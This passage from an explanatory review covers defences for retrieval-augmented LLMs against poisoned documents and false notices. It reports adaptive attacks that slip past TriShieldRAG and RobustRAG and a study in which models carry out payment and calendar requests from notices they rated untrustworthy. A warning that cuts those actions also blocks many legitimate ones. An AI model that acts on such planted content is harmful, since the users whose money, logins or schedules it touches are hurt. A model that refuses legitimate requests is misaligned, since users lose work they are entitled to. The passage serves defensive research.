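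Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence made things worse, raising endorsements from 35 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 per cent on Natural Questions.

They also tested detectors that make the system decline to answer when the retrieved documents look suspicious. One checks for an unusual gap between the documents' relevance scores. With its threshold set to give about 1 per cent false alarms, it stopped 59 of 60 successful attacks when the attacker planted one document for each question. When the attacker planted five, it stopped none of 96. The system retrieved only five documents per question, so the planted ones could fill every place, leaving no genuine documents to compare them with.

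### Attackers who study the defence

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) combined three defences, hoping that an attacker would have to beat all of them. Their system screens documents before storing them, ranks the retrieved ones by trust, and has three LLMs from different developers vote on the answer. It cut the success rate of a standard attack on Natural Questions from 79 to 1 per cent.

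The researchers then attacked their own system. They changed only the formatting of the false documents, and the screening step missed all 500 that they tested. Even with the other two layers in place, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent against a system with no defence. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the defence and 86 per cent without it.

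The layers failed together because the ranking and the vote both depended on the same documents. The three LLMs reached 96 per cent agreement in conditions where nearly 99 per cent of attacks succeeded, so their agreement did not indicate a correct answer. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the system to work until half the documents were false. The measured limits were 21, 25 and 56 per cent on three collections. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that separating the documents, as RobustRAG does, creates more independence than using models from different companies.

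*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 76 per cent against RobustRAG when an attacker adapted the documents to avoid detection, and as low as 5 per cent against its own defence, RAGDefender. The RobustRAG result doesn't necessarily contradict RobustRAG's proof, which covers only certain questions and a limited number of planted documents, but it does show how little protection users can expect outside those limits.

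RAGSentinel did better in its own adaptive tests, where attack success on HotpotQA rose only to about 11 per cent. The attackers knew the method but couldn't query the model RAGSentinel uses to measure documents. By default that model is BGE-M3, which anyone can download, so a real attacker could test documents on a copy. Quan and colleagues describe this stronger attack as an open problem.

### Signed records of origin

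Provenance records help a reader trace a document without judging its contents. Signed content credentials are the most developed kind, and their main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founding members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

A camera, editing program or publisher attaches a record to a file. The record can state when the file was made, how it was edited and whether an AI tool was used. Software then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record and hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to a person, company or device.

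A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key signed this file and record, and that nobody has altered them since. The signer may still have lied. If the Millbrook author signs an invented table of chlorine readings, the signature proves only that it came from the author's site. A camera can likewise sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene.

Signatures are better at preventing impersonation. If a real laboratory signs all its reports, a forger can't sign a fake one in its name without the laboratory's key. The International Burke Institute would have had more trouble attributing articles to real academics if readers expected each academic's signature. An invented laboratory could still sign reports with its own key and pass the check. Signatures could also help trace reprints to a common source, but only if publishers keep the original record attached.

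A missing provenance record proves little, because many honest publishers don't sign their work and websites often strip these records from uploads. A system that rejected unsigned documents would exclude many small newspapers and witnesses, while a well-funded influence operation could sign everything it published.

### Background checks on sources

Knowing who published a document helps only if the reader knows something about the publisher, and models seem poor at judging publishers without help. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models distinguished reliable from unreliable sources barely better than chance. The models relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

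One remedy is to give the model a short description of the publisher's owners, funding, political leaning and record of errors. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) collected 6,709 such descriptions from Media Bias/Fact Check and found that they helped both people and models.

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to use information about sources. A system can discard documents from unreliable publishers, lower their ranking, or show the LLM each passage with a description of its source. One test claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The search returned conflicting reports from the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency. Ge and colleagues report that information about the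 sources made the models significantly better at resolving such conflicts.

The descriptions are hard to produce automatically. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) tested eight models on writing them for 200 news outlets, with and without a collection of 21,921 web documents. The best result, from GPT-4o-mini with the documents, matched 29.9 per cent of the facts in the human-written versions and conflicted with 9.0 per cent. GPT-5-mini conflicted with fewer, 5.5 per cent, but matched only 27.8 per cent. The documents raised its share of matched facts by 3 points and its share of conflicts slightly.

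Those outlets already had a public record. A search for the owner of the Millbrook Gazette would find little except the page its author wrote about it. An accurate background check would show that the site is new and that no outside source describes it. This is useful to know, but it's also true of a genuine new local newspaper.

### Acting on notices a model distrusts

A model that correctly distrusts a source may still carry out its request. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 196 false notices, each paired with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 were requests for payments or login details, and 117 concerned practical matters such as a changed time or place. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to carry out the notice's request with simulated tools, such as a calendar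 or a payment system.

The five models acted on 27 to 99 per cent of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower. The table shows those results, then how often each model acted on all the false and legitimate notices.

| Model | False notices it had distrusted | False, no rating | False, rating first | False, rating and warning | Legitimate, rating first → with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
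| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 98% | 75% | 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% | 91% | 83% | 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 67% | 97% | 72% | 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 27% | 48% | 29% | 7% | 89% → 48% |

Asking for a rating changed the behaviour the rating was supposed to predict. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, and Gemini's rose from 29 to 48 per cent. A test that always asks for a rating first will therefore make an assistant look safer than it is in ordinary use.

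Gemini refused every false request for money or login details but acted on 48 per cent of the practical notices, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 on average. Its decisions seem to have depended more on the kind of action requested than on whether the notice was true. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the models' credibility ratings by almost one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

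Changing the user's request had a larger effect. When the user forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, instead of directly telling it to act, harmful actions fell by 46 per cent and legitimate ones by a similar proportion. The models acted on 27 per cent of the notices they distrusted, down from 67 per cent. Much of the gap between the models' judgement and their actions therefore comes from obeying direct instructions.

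Some of these actions were reasonable. A model can't check whether a fictional college has moved its meeting, and a user who asks for a calendar change may have information the model lacks. The study also counted an action as harmful even if the model warned the user about the notice. But the study also tested 204 attacks adapted from fact-checked claims and fraudulent text messages rather than invented notices, and the four models other than Gemini acted on 65 to 99 per cent of those they distrusted.

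### Warnings and fine-tuning

A short warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. Adding examples of misleading messages didn't improve on it. The warning cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29 to 7 per cent, but its legitimate actions also fell, from 89 to 48 per cent.

Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common false notices are. If 10 of every 1,000 notices are false, the warning would, at these rates, prevent about 2 harmful actions and block about 406 legitimate ones, or roughly 185 for each harmful action prevented. If half of the notices were false, it would block about 2 legitimate actions for each harmful one prevented. A warning could make sense before a bank transfer but be a nuisance before every calendar change.

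Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two models to refuse 249 false notices and to act on 249 legitimate ones. They tested the models on the 204 adapted attacks and 203 legitimate requests.

| Model and test | Acted on attacks, before → after | Acted on legitimate requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% → 70.9% | 97.5% → 99.3% |
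| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% → 43.8% | 97.5% → 99.0% |

For Llama with the rating step, training cut harmful actions by 50 points and legitimate ones by less than 1 point. That is a far better balance than Gemini's warning achieved, although the tests used different notices. Without the rating step, both models still acted on many attacks, and Llama's improvement varied so much between training runs that it may not be reliable.

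Training only on legitimate notices had the opposite effect, raising the rate of harmful actions to at least 97 per cent in every test. A company that fine-tunes an assistant only on examples of completed tasks might therefore make it easier to deceive. The tests used the same tools as the training, and Kanaan and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapted to the trained models.

### Why most alarms can be false

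The rarity of attacks affects alarms as well as warnings. Grounded Monitor, for example, caught about 91 per cent of attack feeds and wrongly flagged 4.4 per cent of ordinary ones. If only 1 per cent of items are attacks, the probability that a flagged item is one is

$$\frac{0.91 \times 0.01}{0.91 \times 0.01 + 0.044 \times 0.99} \approx 0.17.$$

Among 100,000 items, the alarm would catch 910 attacks, miss 90 and wrongly flag 4,356 ordinary items, so about five in six of its alerts would be false.

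| Share of items that are attacks | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If 1 per cent of items are attacks, the alarm would have to flag no more than about 0.9 per cent of ordinary items, while still catching 91 per cent of attacks, for half of its flags to be correct. A second alarm with the same error rates as the first could also help. If their errors were independent, an item that set off both would be an attack 81 per cent of the time, though both alarms would go off for only 83 per cent of attacks. The TriShieldRAG results show that two alarms that read the same documents are unlikely to be independent.

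An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In this example it raises the probability of an attack from 1 to 17 per cent, which may justify a closer look but not deleting an article or telling readers it's false.

### Declining to answer and asking a person

A system can decline to answer a question it can't settle, and Schlichtkrull argues that agents need defined behaviour for missing evidence and for conflicting evidence. The two cases call for different responses. For Millbrook, a useful answer would say that four new websites report contamination and that no independent source confirms it. An answer that said only "not enough evidence" would omit these facts, which matter most.

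Some attackers want the system to abstain, so a test of abstention should include true claims under attack and count the answers the system no longer gives.

People can review the remaining cases, but using the model's confidence to choose them is risky. Dahal and Xiong found some support for this method in a narrow task, judging whether an answer endorsed the attacker's claim. Their LLM judge marked 26 cases as uncertain, and its verdicts on the other 69 matched a human reviewer's in 64 cases. But models were often confident and wrong about restyled news articles.

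The possible harm is a better guide, together with the probability of an attack. If $p$ is the probability that an item is an attack, $r$ the chance that a reviewer catches it, $L$ the loss this would prevent and $c$ the cost of a review, then a review is worthwhile when

$$p\,r\,L > c.$$

Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 70 per cent of attacks. With the alarm described above, reviewing a flagged item is worthwhile if the possible loss exceeds about $420. For an item that didn't set off the alarm, the threshold is about $75,000. Large payments and public health warnings may therefore deserve review even when nothing looks wrong. (The formula leaves out true items that a reviewer wrongly rejects, which would raise both thresholds.)

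Human reviewers also make mistakes. In a study by Ge and colleagues, people judged about 70 per cent of misleading news sources trustworthy. In a study by Kanaan and colleagues, two reviewers fully agreed on which of 60 AI-written texts were problematic, but they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance on whether the others were true or unverifiable. A reviewer would have to make that second judgement in Millbrook.

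Reviewers add most when they can obtain new evidence. A reviewer who phones the hospital can find out whether it admitted eleven patients, but one who only rereads the four articles has no more information than the model. Nichols and colleagues cite research from 2015 that checking one claim can take a journalist a full day. At that rate, the 5,266 alarms from 100,000 items would keep one person busy for about 24 years. An attacker could add to the backlog by publishing harmless stories that set off the alarm.

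A short first review could reduce the load, for example by asking only whether any source outside the original group confirms the claim. If reviewers also recorded what they checked, others could find their mistakes. Wei and colleagues list human review that others can audit among the field's main open problems.
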